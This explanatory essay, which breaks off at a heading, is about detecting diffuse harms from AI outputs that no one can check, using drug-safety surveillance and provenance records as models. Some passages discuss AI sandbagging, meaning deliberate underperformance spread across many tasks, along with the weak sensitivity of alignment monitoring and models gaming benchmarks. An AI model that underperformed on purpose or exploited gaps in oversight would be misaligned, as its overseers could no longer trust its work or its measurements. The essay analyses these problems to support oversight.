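# Aggregate surveillance for diffuse harms from AI outputs that no one can check

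## Why some errors in AI work can be seen only in totals

Aggregate surveillance means continually collecting and comparing outcome records across a population to find changes that single cases do not show. Drug regulators have done this for decades. One reason to try it on AI is that people now ask AI systems for work they cannot check. A manager who wants a summary of forty contracts has not read them, and reading them would take more time than the summary saves. A small firm that has a model write its payroll software may employ nobody who can read code. Such work is unverifiable output, which is AI work that the recipient cannot confirm is correct on delivery with reasonable effort. Whether work is unverifiable depends partly on the recipient, since a contract lawyer with a free week could verify the summary.

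Some of this output is wrong. If the errors are spread thinly across millions of uses, and each loses somebody an hour or a modest sum of money, the result is a diffuse harm. The total may be large even though no single case is serious or clearly the fault of AI.

When an AI agent deletes a company's customer database, the incident has a date, a victim and a log file, and somebody will report it. A diffuse harm, such as a gradual decline in quality, has none of these. For example, a developer might update a model to a version that misreads contract clauses slightly more often. Or the model might stay the same while its users grow confident and give it harder clauses. In both cases the same kinds of errors occur as before, but more often, and no one can detect that increase by examining a single case.

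Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a similar distinction in its August 2026 *Risk Report* on catastrophic risk. The report separates "diffuse sandbagging", which is deliberate underperformance spread across a great many tasks, from the other reversible threats that could arise inside the company. For those other threats, Anthropic relies on repetition, because a misaligned model would probably act many times, some of those acts would occur where monitors operate, and catching one would be enough to start a response. This reasoning is much weaker for sandbagging, because every model produces some poor work and catching one example proves very little. Anthropic still concludes, on separate grounds, that catastrophic harm from diffuse sandbagging is likely to be mitigated. The motive makes little difference at first to anyone counting outcomes, since deliberate and accidental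 shortfalls both appear as a change in a rate.

### Three kinds of output

How much a count of errors can reveal depends on whether the errors ever come to light.

Some output can be checked later, but checking takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, uses a short financial brief that gives revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, drawn from their quarterly filings. Anyone with the filings can verify every figure. The paper estimates that, at an error rate of 5%, a full check takes 27 minutes and skipping it loses an expected 30 minutes, which is close to a tie. When the experimenters gave drafts with that error rate to an AI reviewer that could look up the statements line by line, it checked every line in 54% of cases.

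Checking becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. If the average time lost by skipping a check is proportional to the error rate, it falls to 6 minutes at a rate of 1%, and a sensible person stops spending 27 minutes to avoid it. A later rise from 1.0% to 1.2% would add only about one minute to that loss, far too little to make checking worthwhile again. So errors that anyone could find may go unnoticed, and the AI's work can start to get worse just where people have good reason to have stopped checking. An organisation can still measure the error rate by fully checking a random sample, which makes this the easiest kind of output to monitor.

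Other errors show only through their consequences. For example, payroll code may pass its tests and then underpay part-time staff in the first month with a public holiday. No affordable inspection would have found the fault before then. Even once the underpayment appears, its cause is hard to identify, because the fault may lie in the code, in the hours a supervisor entered, or in a tax rule that changed after the tests.

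Some AI output is never checked, and no later event reveals its errors. A hiring manager who rejects an applicant because of an AI summary will not learn how good an employee that applicant would have been. Errors like this are never recorded, so counting cannot include them.

### What a count is made of

A simple identity governs any count of harms:

recorded events = number of uses × harm per use × chance that a harm is noticed and recorded

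Harm per use means the average number of harmful errors in one use, so an error rate of 1% gives 0.01.

Suppose a model's error rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, and a reviewer with perfect judgment checks 50 pieces of its work. The reviewer would expect to find 0.5 errors before the change and 0.6 after it. About 60% of such batches would contain no errors before the change, and about 55% would contain none after it. Fifty items are too few to detect this increase reliably, even for a reviewer who makes no mistakes.

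Over 10 million uses, the same change raises the number of errors from 100,000 to 120,000. Most of these errors will never surface, but if one in 100 does, the number on record rises from 1,000 to 1,200. If errors surface independently of one another, chance typically moves a count of 1,000 by about 32 (its square root) in either direction, so a rise of 200 is far too large to be chance. An analyst who holds all the records can therefore detect a change that no individual reviewer could see.

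The analyst cannot tell from the count alone why it rose. Any of the three factors can produce the same 1,200 records, and changes in two of them can offset each other and leave the count unchanged.

| What happened | Uses | Errors per 100 uses | Records per 100 errors | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| The AI work got worse | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1,200 |
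| People used it more | 12 million | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1,200 |
| People reported more | 10 million | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1,200 |
| Worse work, less reporting | 10 million | 1.2 | 0.83 | 1,000 |

Growth in use is the most common of these explanations while a technology is spreading. To rule it out, an analyst needs the total number of uses behind the count. Changes in reporting are harder to rule out. A newspaper story about AI errors may prompt people to report faults that they would have quietly fixed the week before. The bottom row is the worst case, because error rates are up by a fifth and the records show no change. This could easily happen, because people who come to trust a tool check its output less closely.

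The recording factor can even fall to zero. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, describes a case. Anthropic runs classifiers, automatic filters that block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026 they did not operate on traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, through which some 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the count of flagged exchanges for those eleven months would have been zero whatever people typed. The raw transcripts survived, and when Anthropic later ran a model over them, it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. This case involved misuse rather than declining quality, but in both, a low count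 may only mean that problems weren't recorded.

### Why better reviewers do not solve the problem

Unlike the reviewer in the worked example, real reviewers have imperfect judgment. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, planted errors among the system's judgments and asked experts how far they agreed with each judgment. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct judgments. They caught 51% of the false positives, which credited a video with something that was not there, and 40% of the false negatives, which missed something that was there.

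A reviewer with those rates would raise an average of 5.17 objections to the example's batch of 50 before the decline and 5.20 after it, and nearly all of them would be false alarms. The real figures could well be worse, because about a quarter of the ratings in the study concerned planted errors, and people may be less watchful when only one item in a hundred is wrong.

Reviewers cannot judge some work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, sorts research tasks by how well people can judge the results. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria on which experts agree, while fuzzy tasks do not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. In others, human judgment is systematically flawed, so adding more judges of the same sort does not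 average out the mistakes.

The paper, which is about alignment research (the effort to make AI systems reliably act as their developers intend), gives several reasons why reviewers will find AI errors harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems also make mistakes that no colleague would make, where reviewers don't think to look. For instance, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Some arguments may be too hard for any human to follow. And because copies of a model share weights and training data, their errors tend to coincide, which makes a second opinion from another copy less useful. Shared errors also matter for diffuse harm, because one update can shift the error rate for every user of a model at once, whereas a thousand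 human contract readers would not all get worse in the same week.

Outcome records can reveal errors that a reviewer cannot detect. A weak chess player cannot tell which of two grandmasters chose the better move, but can count how many games each one wins. Bowkis and colleagues observe that most fields find mistakes through iteration, as later research or the behaviour of real systems reveals them. They argue that alignment research cannot depend on this, because a mistake might be discovered only through the release of a dangerous system. Aggregate surveillance has the same limit, so it suits harms small enough that people can suffer many of them before anyone reacts.

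A recent outside review shows how much the recording factor matters when experts judge a company's tests. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities are limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

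That last doubt is about sensitivity, the chance that a test picks up a problem that exists. The main disagreement in METR (2026), a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, was also over the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment. If nobody knows the sensitivity, a short list of alarming findings fits a safe model under good tests and a less safe model under poor ones equally well. The October review was fairly light and based solely on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. The review also covers catastrophic risks rather than everyday errors such as clumsy contract summaries. But frontier models are among the most closely examined AI systems, and if the sensitivity of their tests is in doubt, nobody should assume that checks on a small firm's payroll code are sensitive. *Evidence about risk should be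 transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues more broadly that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would undermine human control, and that good benchmark scores may mean only that training taught the models to game the benchmarks.

### The parts of a surveillance system

Several fields already monitor products that nobody can fully vet in advance. Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects once a medicine is on sale and look for reactions that occur more often than expected. Software teams log the defects that users and engineers find and try to trace each one to the code change that introduced it. Retraction monitors keep databases of the scientific papers that journals have withdrawn and the reasons why, so that anyone can compare fields, publishers and years.

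All of them follow the same five steps, shown here with the payroll software. The first is to record exposure, meaning which firms run AI-written payroll code and ideally which model wrote it and when. The second is to choose an outcome that people record consistently, such as a corrected payslip. The third is to compare the rate of corrections at those firms with a baseline, the rate expected without the AI effect. The baseline might come from similar firms with human-written code or from the same firms a year earlier. The fourth is to identify a signal, which is a clear excess over the baseline. The fifth is to investigate, because a signal does not yet establish a cause. The firms that adopted AI code may also have had the messiest records.

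Attribution means settling that question by showing that the AI code caused the extra corrections and did not merely coincide with them. The last step is response, in which someone with authority has to warn the firms, fix the model or withdraw it. Until that happens, the payslips will keep being wrong at the same rate.

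## How drug safety monitoring finds harms that individual doctors miss

Medicines go on sale after trials that are usually too small and too short to reveal every harm. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000 and its maker tests it on 3,000 people, there is a 74% chance that nobody in the trials will have the reaction. *Actions following adverse drug events* points out that trials also tend to recruit fairly healthy people with few other illnesses. The people who later take the drug may be old, frail and on several other medicines. A six-month trial also cannot reveal a harm that takes eighteen months to develop.

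Each doctor then prescribes the drug to a few dozen patients. A doctor who sees a rash the day after a first dose will suspect the drug. But when a 70-year-old who takes a painkiller for arthritis has a heart attack, the doctor has no particular reason to suspect the painkiller, because the heart attack looks like any other.

### The route of a report

The older kind of drug monitoring relies on spontaneous reports from people who happen to notice a suspected harm. In Switzerland, a report must identify at least a patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and a reaction (Weber, Bartel and colleagues, 2026, *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*). Staff at Swissmedic, the national regulator, then code the reaction using MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary, so that analysts can count reports of the same reaction together even when doctors word it differently.

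National centres send their reports to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains. The WHO programme behind it began in 1968, a few years after the thalidomide disaster. The database held over 40 million reports at the end of 2024, according to a profile titled *VigiBase*. In the United States, doctors and patients can report directly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers also forward the reports they receive. They must expedite any that describe a serious reaction not mentioned on the drug's label, according to Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*.

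### Comparing reports with other reports

The number of reports on a drug depends on how widely the drug is used and on reporting habits, as well as on how much harm it causes. Analysts work around this with disproportionality analysis, which involves checking whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on all the others.

Take a database of 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern the drug of interest.

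| | Reports naming the event | Reports of other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 | 99,000 |

Regulators and researchers commonly use three measures:

proportional reporting ratio (PRR) = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

reporting odds ratio (ROR) = (a × d) ÷ (b × c)

information component (IC) = log₂ [(a + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5)], where E = (a + b) × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + c + d)

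The event appears in 2% of the reports on this drug and in about 0.2% of the reports on the others, so the PRR is about 9.9. The ROR, which compares odds instead of shares, is 10.1. The two measures are close because the event is uncommon.

The information component (IC), which the Uppsala centre uses, compares the observed count with E, the count expected if drug and event were unrelated. Here E is 2.2 and the IC is about 2.9. The formula adds one half to each count before taking their ratio, and each extra point of IC means that ratio doubles. Adding the halves keeps very small counts from producing inflated scores. If a single report arrives where 0.01 were expected, the raw ratio is 100, but with the halves added it drops to about 3.

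Analysts also set minimum thresholds. *Real-world study of adverse events associated with sodium zirconium cyclosilicate* required at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, a chi-squared value (a measure of how far the counts depart from chance) of at least 4, and a 95% confidence interval for the ROR that lay entirely above 1. The example passes easily, with a chi-squared value of about 138 and a lower confidence limit of 6.3.

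The drug therefore has a signal, but people who take it are not necessarily 9.9 times as likely to suffer the event, because the 20 reports might come from 10,000 patients or from 10 million. The ratio can also change when the risk of the event does not. If another 1,000 reports arrived about the same drug, all of them about nausea, the event's share would halve and the PRR would fall to about 5. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) criticizes several published analyses for misreading such ratios as proof of cause, as rates of harm or as a ranking of risks. *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Essentials* (2025) describes how the FDA's reviewers weigh reports with other data before deciding whether a drug caused an event.

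However, the method's ratios barely move if twice as many people take the drug, or if doctors become twice as willing to report everything about it, because all the drug's counts double. The method therefore deals with two of the innocent explanations for a rising count, provided that the change affects every kind of event equally.

### Missing, late and crowded reports

Reporting is uneven. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official system. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and it was still 85% for specific combinations of a drug and a serious reaction.

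Newer figures are no better. Weber and colleagues studied four Swiss hospitals that had sent Swissmedic an average of 18 reports a year, although Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious reactions. They searched the hospitals' diagnosis codes for admissions that a drug had probably caused, read the patients' charts, and estimated about 500 such admissions a year. Screening a chart took a median of one minute, and compiling and sending a confirmed report took eight. Because the work takes so little time, much of the shortfall may have arisen because nobody was looking systematically.

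The ratios would not change if doctors missed 94% of every type of reaction to every drug, but the share they miss varies. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared US reports with the numbers expected from drug use and known reaction rates. It estimated that between 0.01% and 44% of statin reactions were reported, depending on the statin and the reaction. With differences that large, a high ratio may reflect what doctors think is worth reporting. The FDA has also warned of possible under-reporting in rural and low-income areas and among people with limited English, so harms concentrated in those groups may escape notice.

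Publicity, by contrast, inflates the count. Merck withdrew rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller sold as Vioxx, in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, found 2,422 reports of heart attacks on the drug in VigiBase. In about 93% of them, the heart attack happened before the withdrawal but was reported only after warnings about the risk. The signal crossed the usual threshold in the last quarter of 2004, just after the withdrawal, and reports surged again in 2006 and 2008.

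Lawyers wrote some of the reports. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports*, an analysis of the FDA's database, found that lawyers' reports on rofecoxib grew substantially between the publication of the first worrying trial and the label warning, while doctors' reports stayed level. Doctors were evidently reporting something early on, yet VigiBase apparently showed nothing until late 2003. The search terms that Patadia and colleagues list include "acute myocardial infarction" but not "myocardial infarction", the more general term for a heart attack, so their search may have missed some early reports.

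Reports about one product can also hide a harm from another, a problem called masking. Each product is compared with the others in the database, so a product with a great many reports of an event raises the level that every other product must exceed. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, a 2026 study of bone death in US reports, measured the effect with 34 control drugs. Without masking, their reporting odds ratios should have been around 1, but the median was 0.16. Removing the reports on two groups of drugs, one of them the subject of lawsuits, removed 58% of the cases and raised the median to 0.38. At the original median, a drug that truly doubled the odds would have scored about 0.32 and looked protective.

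A dominant product can also hide its own signal. The expected count E includes the product's own reports, so if one drug accounts for half of the database, its observed count can never exceed twice the expected count, even if every report of the event names that drug. The PRR avoids this limit because it leaves the drug out of its own comparison group, but other products can still mask a signal. Drug regulators can usually tolerate masking. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, where one medicine supplied 51.3% of the comparison pool, notes that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects events that people rarely report.

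### Rofecoxib

The FDA approved rofecoxib in 1999 based on trials lasting three to six months in low-risk patients, according to *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*. Over 80 million people worldwide took it before it left the market.

The first strong warning came in June 2000, about a year after launch, when the FDA received the results of VIGOR, a trial that compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller. About 0.5% of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen. Many people took this to mean that naproxen protected the heart. To explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent about four heart attacks in five. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni et al., 2004) pooled the observational studies of naproxen and found a reduction in heart attacks of about 14%.

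Jüni and colleagues also pooled the randomised trials of rofecoxib in the order the results had accumulated. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk on rofecoxib was 2.3 times that in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). They concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

In April 2002 a warning about heart attacks and strokes went onto the drug's label, and sales continued. Large observational studies also suggested these risks, but Merck maintained that the studies were flawed and that only randomised trials could settle the question. Neither Merck nor the FDA started a trial designed to do so.

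The APPROVe trial tested whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* reports that 46 patients on the drug had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on placebo (1.50 against 0.78 per 100 patient-years). The difference emerged only after 18 months of treatment, so trials lasting three to six months could not have shown that pattern. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on September 30, 2004.

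At those rates, individual doctors could not easily have noticed the harm. A doctor with 20 patients on rofecoxib, all at the same risk as the trial's participants, would have seen about one extra event every seven years, along with about one that would have happened anyway. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, cite a figure of 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, which potentially means 1.3 million among the drug's 80 million users worldwide. This total is rough at best, because it applies the trial's excess risk to everyone, including people who took the drug for only a few weeks.

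### How soon could medical records have raised the alarm?

Active surveillance means routinely analysing records that people keep for other purposes, such as prescriptions and hospital bills. It does not require anyone to suspect the drug, because hospitals record heart attacks anyway and prescription records show who was taking what.

Several teams have gone back to the years when rofecoxib was on sale to see what such records would have revealed. In *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, Brown and colleagues (2007) applied a sequential test to historical data from nine US health plans. This kind of test lets analysts look again each time new data arrive without letting false alarms accumulate. The study, which included rofecoxib, covered five known pairs of drug and harm and two control pairs with no known link. The test flagged four of the five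 known harms, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began, and neither of the controls. For a drug launched in May 1999 and monitored from the first day, that range runs from June 2000 to August 2002, and even the later date is two years before Merck acted.

European records might have revealed rofecoxib's heart risk sooner. Patadia and colleagues analysed databases covering about 30 million people in four countries and found a strong association between the drug and heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000, within months of its first appearance in those records. The estimated risk was 4.5 times that of people not taking the drug. That estimate later settled at around twice the risk, and the method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users, so the early figure may partly reflect which patients got the new drug first. Delays in obtaining the data could also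 have added six to twelve months to detection.

How soon a harm is detected depends heavily on the study design. Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried two designs on the same British general practice records. The first compared people who had suffered a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure with similar rofecoxib patients who had not, and the signal appeared after three years. The second compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with the same patient's use in earlier months, and the signal appeared after two years. The second design removes every fixed difference between people, such as their genes or long-standing habits. But rising prescriptions inflate its result, because patients are then more likely to be on the drug in any later month. Use of a successful drug is expected to rise in its first years, so the signal may have appeared earlier partly as an artefact of the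 design.

All three teams also knew which drug and which harm to look for. A live system has to search many combinations, and the more it searches, the more false alarms it produces unless its thresholds are made stricter. *The Tell-Tale Heart*, an earlier study of rofecoxib and heart attacks in a hospital population, makes the same point about searching many drugs at once.

Still, in the replays, the alarm would probably have come between 2000 and 2002, and the trial evidence was already substantial by the end of 2000. Better surveillance would have strengthened the case and perhaps made it harder to dismiss, but most of the delay came after there was evidence to act on.

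### The law of 2007 and Sentinel

The reforms that followed addressed both problems. FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* explains that the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required the agency to build an active system for identifying the risks of products already on sale. BTW Media notes in a review of the case that reforms in this period also gave the FDA stronger powers to require studies and label changes after approval, though rofecoxib was only part of a wider argument about drug safety. According to *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers*, three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines over four drugs, including rofecoxib, partly for failing to inform the FDA and doctors about serious reactions.

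The FDA announced full-scale operation of its active system, Sentinel, in 2016, nine years after the Act. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but convert them to a common format. FDA analysts can then send each of them the same query, such as how many people who started a certain drug were hospitalized with a bleed within 90 days, and combine the answers. Unlike a collection of spontaneous reports, these records include patients who were not harmed, so analysts have the denominator they need to calculate how often a harm occurs.

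In October 2025 the Sentinel Initiative (2025) counted 138.7 million members whose records were still growing, and 25.2 billion pharmacy dispensings in all. Its records cover 405 million patients for an average of only 3.7 years each, or 1.5 billion person-years in total, and a patient who changes insurer may reappear as a new person. A harm that takes ten years to develop would therefore be hard to track. A mild harm that never sends anybody to a doctor would not be in the records at all, so the FDA still needs people to report such harms.

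### The same table for AI

*Algorithmovigilance, Lessons From Pharmacovigilance* proposes adapting drug safety methods to AI in healthcare. The same methods could apply to AI more generally, with a model version in place of the drug and a type of failure in place of the reaction. Suppose a database held 100,000 reports of AI failures, most of them about one popular model.

| | Reports of misread contract clauses | Reports of other failures | Total |
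|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, current version | 2,400 | 57,600 | 60,000 |
| All other models | 400 | 39,600 | 40,000 |

Misread clauses make up 4% of the reports on Model A and 1% of the rest, so the PRR is 4. But the expected count for Model A is 1,680, and the observed count of 2,400 is only 1.4 times that. Because Model A accounts for 60% of all reports, its count could never exceed 1.67 times the expected count, even if it were responsible for every misread clause in the database. A threshold of twice the expected count would therefore never flag it. This problem is less severe for drug regulators, whose reports cover many different medicines, than it would be in a market where a few models do most of the work.

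The PRR can also fail if reports are labeled with the wrong model. Suppose half of the reports on "other models" concern products that run on Model A under another brand, with the same 4% share of misread clauses. The comparison group's share then rises to 2.5%, and the PRR falls to 1.6, below the usual threshold of 2. A general decline in quality is even harder to detect with the PRR. If an update made every kind of failure 20% more common, the shares would stay the same, so no ratio in the table would change. An analyst would need failure rates per use to detect the increase.

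Drug monitoring can supply such rates because of routine administrative arrangements. Each medicine has a standard name across pharmacies. Prescriptions are dated, so analysts can tell whether the drug came before the illness. Hospitals code diagnoses in a standard way, and a regulator can order a warning. One insurer often pays for both the drug and the hospital stay and files them under the same member number, which links the two. An AI developer's billing log may show which model a law firm used on a given day, but if the firm loses money a year later on a clause the model misread, that loss will be recorded in someone else's files.

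## Recording where AI was used

A firm that uses a model to write its payroll software may not record which model wrote it or when. If corrected payslips then become more common across an industry, an analyst who doesn't know which firms run AI-written code can't compare those firms with the rest.

To support a comparison, an exposure record must identify the AI system and its version, because a decline may begin with a single update. It must also give the task, since error rates differ between tasks, and the date, since the AI can't have caused a harm that began before it did the work. The record should also show how much of the work the AI did and what people changed afterwards. If a supervisor rewrote the AI's rule for holiday pay, a fault in the rewritten rule is not evidence about the AI.

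The model's version is especially easy to leave out of records, because a developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Suppose a new model arrives halfway through a month and makes 20% more errors than the old one. A firm that records only the product's name and the month will see errors rise by about 10%, but it will have no record connecting the rise to the update.

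Provenance data are records or marks that connect a piece of work to the system that produced it. Several kinds already exist, but none contains everything on this list.

### Traces in software

Software has the richest public records of AI use. Developers save each change to a program as a commit, which carries an author, a date and a message. Some AI tools commit from their own accounts. Others add a trailer, a line at the end of the message that names the tool as co-author. The project's host holds these records, and anyone can read them if the project is open-source.

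In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for agent accounts, signatures in commit messages, tool names attached to developers' names, and configuration files that tools leave in a project. In a snapshot from October 2025, they found 850,157 commits involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A search for its account alone would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. In hand-checked samples, every account match was correct, as were 75% of the signature matches in that snapshot and about 90% in a later one.

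The way developers submit work also affects which traces of AI use remain. Many send a pull request, a bundle of commits that a project's maintainers review before merging it into the main code. Some projects then combine the bundle into a single commit, which can erase the agent's name. One census attributes 814,522 pull requests to OpenAI's Codex and 5,137 to Claude Code, but the October snapshot contains only 843 Codex commits. The type of work differs too. New features made up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but 21% of its classified commits. An analyst who looked only at pull requests or only at commits would misjudge both the amount of AI work and its nature.

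Records of AI use also depend on the tools' settings. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that users of Claude Code can reword its attribution and users of Cursor can switch it off. One popular code editor changed its default for naming GitHub's Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases. A new default can therefore look like a sudden change in AI use.

*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) counted explicit marks of AI use in 5,682 repositories that much other software depends on. The share of commits with a mark rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Much of that rise came from Claude Code, whose trailers appeared in 97 commits in December and 2,037 in March. Ten repositories supplied 41% of the year's marked commits, so comparing marked with unmarked work would partly mean comparing those ten projects with all the others. An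 analyst would also first have to standardise the 231 different names that the marks used for AI tools.

### Disclosed, silent and untraced work

Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, show how much AI work the most visible labels miss. They studied 349,156 pull requests, opened between January 2025 and May 2026, to files that set up servers, networks and access rights. They called an agent "disclosed" if an AI account had opened the pull request or if the pull request's description carried an agent's signature. They searched every commit in the remaining pull requests using 14 signature rules, and called the agent "silent" if they found a match.

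| Apparent author | Pull requests | Share merged | Difference from human work in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, or no trace of AI | 199,343 | 78.9% | – |
| Automation bot | 111,192 | 51.8% | −29.9 points |
| Silent agent | 27,842 | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Disclosed agent | 10,779 | 76.3% | −10.4 points |

The last column also adjusts for the size of the change, the software tool and the month.

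Of the 38,621 pull requests with some trace of an AI agent, 28% disclosed it. The rest were "silent", but the developers may not have been hiding anything. They may have submitted the agent's commits under their own names and left the commit trailers in place. Silent agents have outnumbered disclosed ones every month since November 2025, and the gap is growing. An unknown number of the 199,343 apparently human pull requests also involved AI that left no trace.

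The human baseline needs to be labeled as accurately as the AI work. The automation bots are older programs that mostly update software to newer versions. A record that separated only AI agents from everyone else would count these bots as people. That would lower the "human" merge rate from 78.9% to about 69%, and both groups of AI work would then look better than human work.

### What authors declare

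A declaration can include details that commit trailers don't, such as which parts of a paper AI drafted and who checked them. Journals hold the declarations for papers, and project maintainers or clients may hold them for other work. A declaration's accuracy depends on the author's honesty, memory and idea of what counts as AI use.

Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI had only provided autocompletion. The commits carried no agent signature, so the public record doesn't show who was right, and a dataset built from signatures would label the work as human.

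Authors also have reasons not to disclose AI use. In the table above, disclosed agents' work fares worse than undisclosed agents' work in the same repositories. The gap is also large for Copilot. Maintainers merged 86.6% of its pull requests when a developer submitted its commits and 70.3% when the agent opened the request itself. Barrak and colleagues point out that reviewers may look harder at work with a visible AI author, or developers may supervise such work less. Either way, a developer who sees these figures may prefer to submit the work personally.

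The same reluctance seems to exist in science. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites research finding that academic authors often do not disclose their use of AI. It also cites a survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 reported using AI for help with writing.

### Watermarks and signed metadata

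An AI provider can mark its output before anyone else receives it. Signed metadata is a tamper-evident note inside a file, which might show that an AI system made the file and when. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. In text, the model typically favours some words over near-equivalents according to a secret rule, and software that uses the rule can find the pattern in a long enough passage. The mark stays with the work, but the provider may control the tool that reads it.

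Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) summarises the EU's code of practice on such marks. Signatories generally combine at least two methods. For images, audio, video and PDFs, they add a watermark and signed, time-stamped metadata. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it gets only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) is exempt. A clause in a contract or a diagnosis in a patient's notes can easily be shorter than that.

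Paraphrasing or translating text also weakens its watermark, and computer code has fewer interchangeable words in which to hide one. Even a perfect watermark would usually show only that a certain provider's system generated a passage. It would not show whether an expert had checked the passage or what the passage was for.

### Estimates from vocabulary

Researchers can estimate how many papers involved AI even when the papers aren't labelled. Holzwarth and colleagues did this for 1,194,287 open-access biomedical papers published from 2017 to 2025, using words that chatbots use unusually often, such as "delves" and "potential". They fitted a straight line to each word's frequency in 2018–2022 and extended it to predict how often people would have used the word without AI.

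The word "these", for example, appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against a prediction of 33%. If β is the share of abstracts that involved AI, then

observed frequency = (1 − β) × frequency without AI + β × frequency with AI

Nobody can observe the frequency with AI directly, but it cannot exceed 100%. That gives a minimum:

β ≥ (observed − predicted) ÷ (1 − predicted) = 0.17 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 0.25

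So at least a quarter of the abstracts involved AI. The researchers then counted papers that contained any word from a larger set. If the set is well chosen, almost every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of the words, so the minimum approaches the true share. By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI in December 2025.

A full paper counts towards the 89% if AI was used anywhere in it, even to correct the English. The estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections, based on random samples of 255 words, which make sections of different lengths comparable. Use also varied by country, from 28% in the UK to 85% in South Korea over all of 2025, though the UK figure may be too low because the researchers did not choose the words separately for each country.

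Other estimates differ widely. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) estimated that around 10% of 2024 papers showed signs of AI, while Holzwarth and colleagues' figure for full biomedical papers that year is 52%. The gap is partly due to the samples, but many earlier methods also gave only a minimum. Two methods can also disagree on the same papers. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), a vocabulary method gave 28.2% for computer science review papers from 2025, and a commercial detector gave 43.3%.

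The 89% also depends on the straight line still being accurate three years after ChatGPT appeared. Some people may have picked up chatbot vocabulary in their own writing, which would inflate the estimate, and others now avoid it, which would lower it. The Wiley survey makes a high figure plausible, but its respondents were a different group, so it cannot confirm the exact number.

Anyone with the texts can make vocabulary estimates, without cooperation from authors or AI companies. The estimates work well for groups of papers, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses a similar one to examine the link between AI use and invented references. But they cannot reliably show which of two papers involved AI, so they do not provide an exposure record for individual papers.

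### Classifiers for individual items

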